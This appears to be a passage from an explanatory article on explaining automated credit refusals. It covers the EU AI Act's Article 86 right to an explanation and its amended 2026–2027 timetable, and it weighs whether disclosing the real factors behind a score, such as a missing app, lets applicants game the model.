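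Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems as the basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone, even if a person has the final say. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so this right too concerns why the lender refused. It does not entitle the applicant to a list of changes that would reverse the decision or improve their finances.

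The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the new timetable. Article 86 already applies, because it has no separate date and the Act's general date is still 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most duties on such systems, will not apply to the category that includes credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on credit decisions before December 2027, but the GDPR right does not depend on the high-risk classification.

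### Do real reasons invite gaming?

A lender that names the missing app as a reason also tells applicants how to get a loan without becoming more likely to repay it. The applicant in the example would then borrow with a 32% chance of default, which could hurt both the applicant and the lender. If enough people did the same, careful applicants would lose their loans too. König and colleagues add that a lender promising to honour such a change commits itself to misclassifying people.

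But an applicant who is told only to save and earn more cannot object to the app. König and colleagues themselves distinguish advice on what to do from explanations for contesting a decision, which have to reflect the factors the model actually used. They imagine someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might lower the person's risk, but it would hide the reason they most need to know. König and colleagues suggest also telling such people, for example, that the predicted risk would have been lower for someone from another country.

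The risk of gaming is a good reason not to recommend the app, but it is not a good reason to hide the app's effect on the score. The lender can say that the missing app lowered the score, that installing one won't improve the chance of repayment and may not raise future scores, and that saving €8,000 more would improve both. Some applicants will install the app anyway. The lender could prevent this by dropping the app from the model, but the model would be somewhat less accurate. If half of applicants are careful at every level of salary and savings, the new model would give a score of 73 to everyone with a salary of €40,000 and savings of €8,000, and so refuse careful applicants with a 78% chance of repaying. Retraining the old model after every applicant had installed the app would also give these applicants 73.
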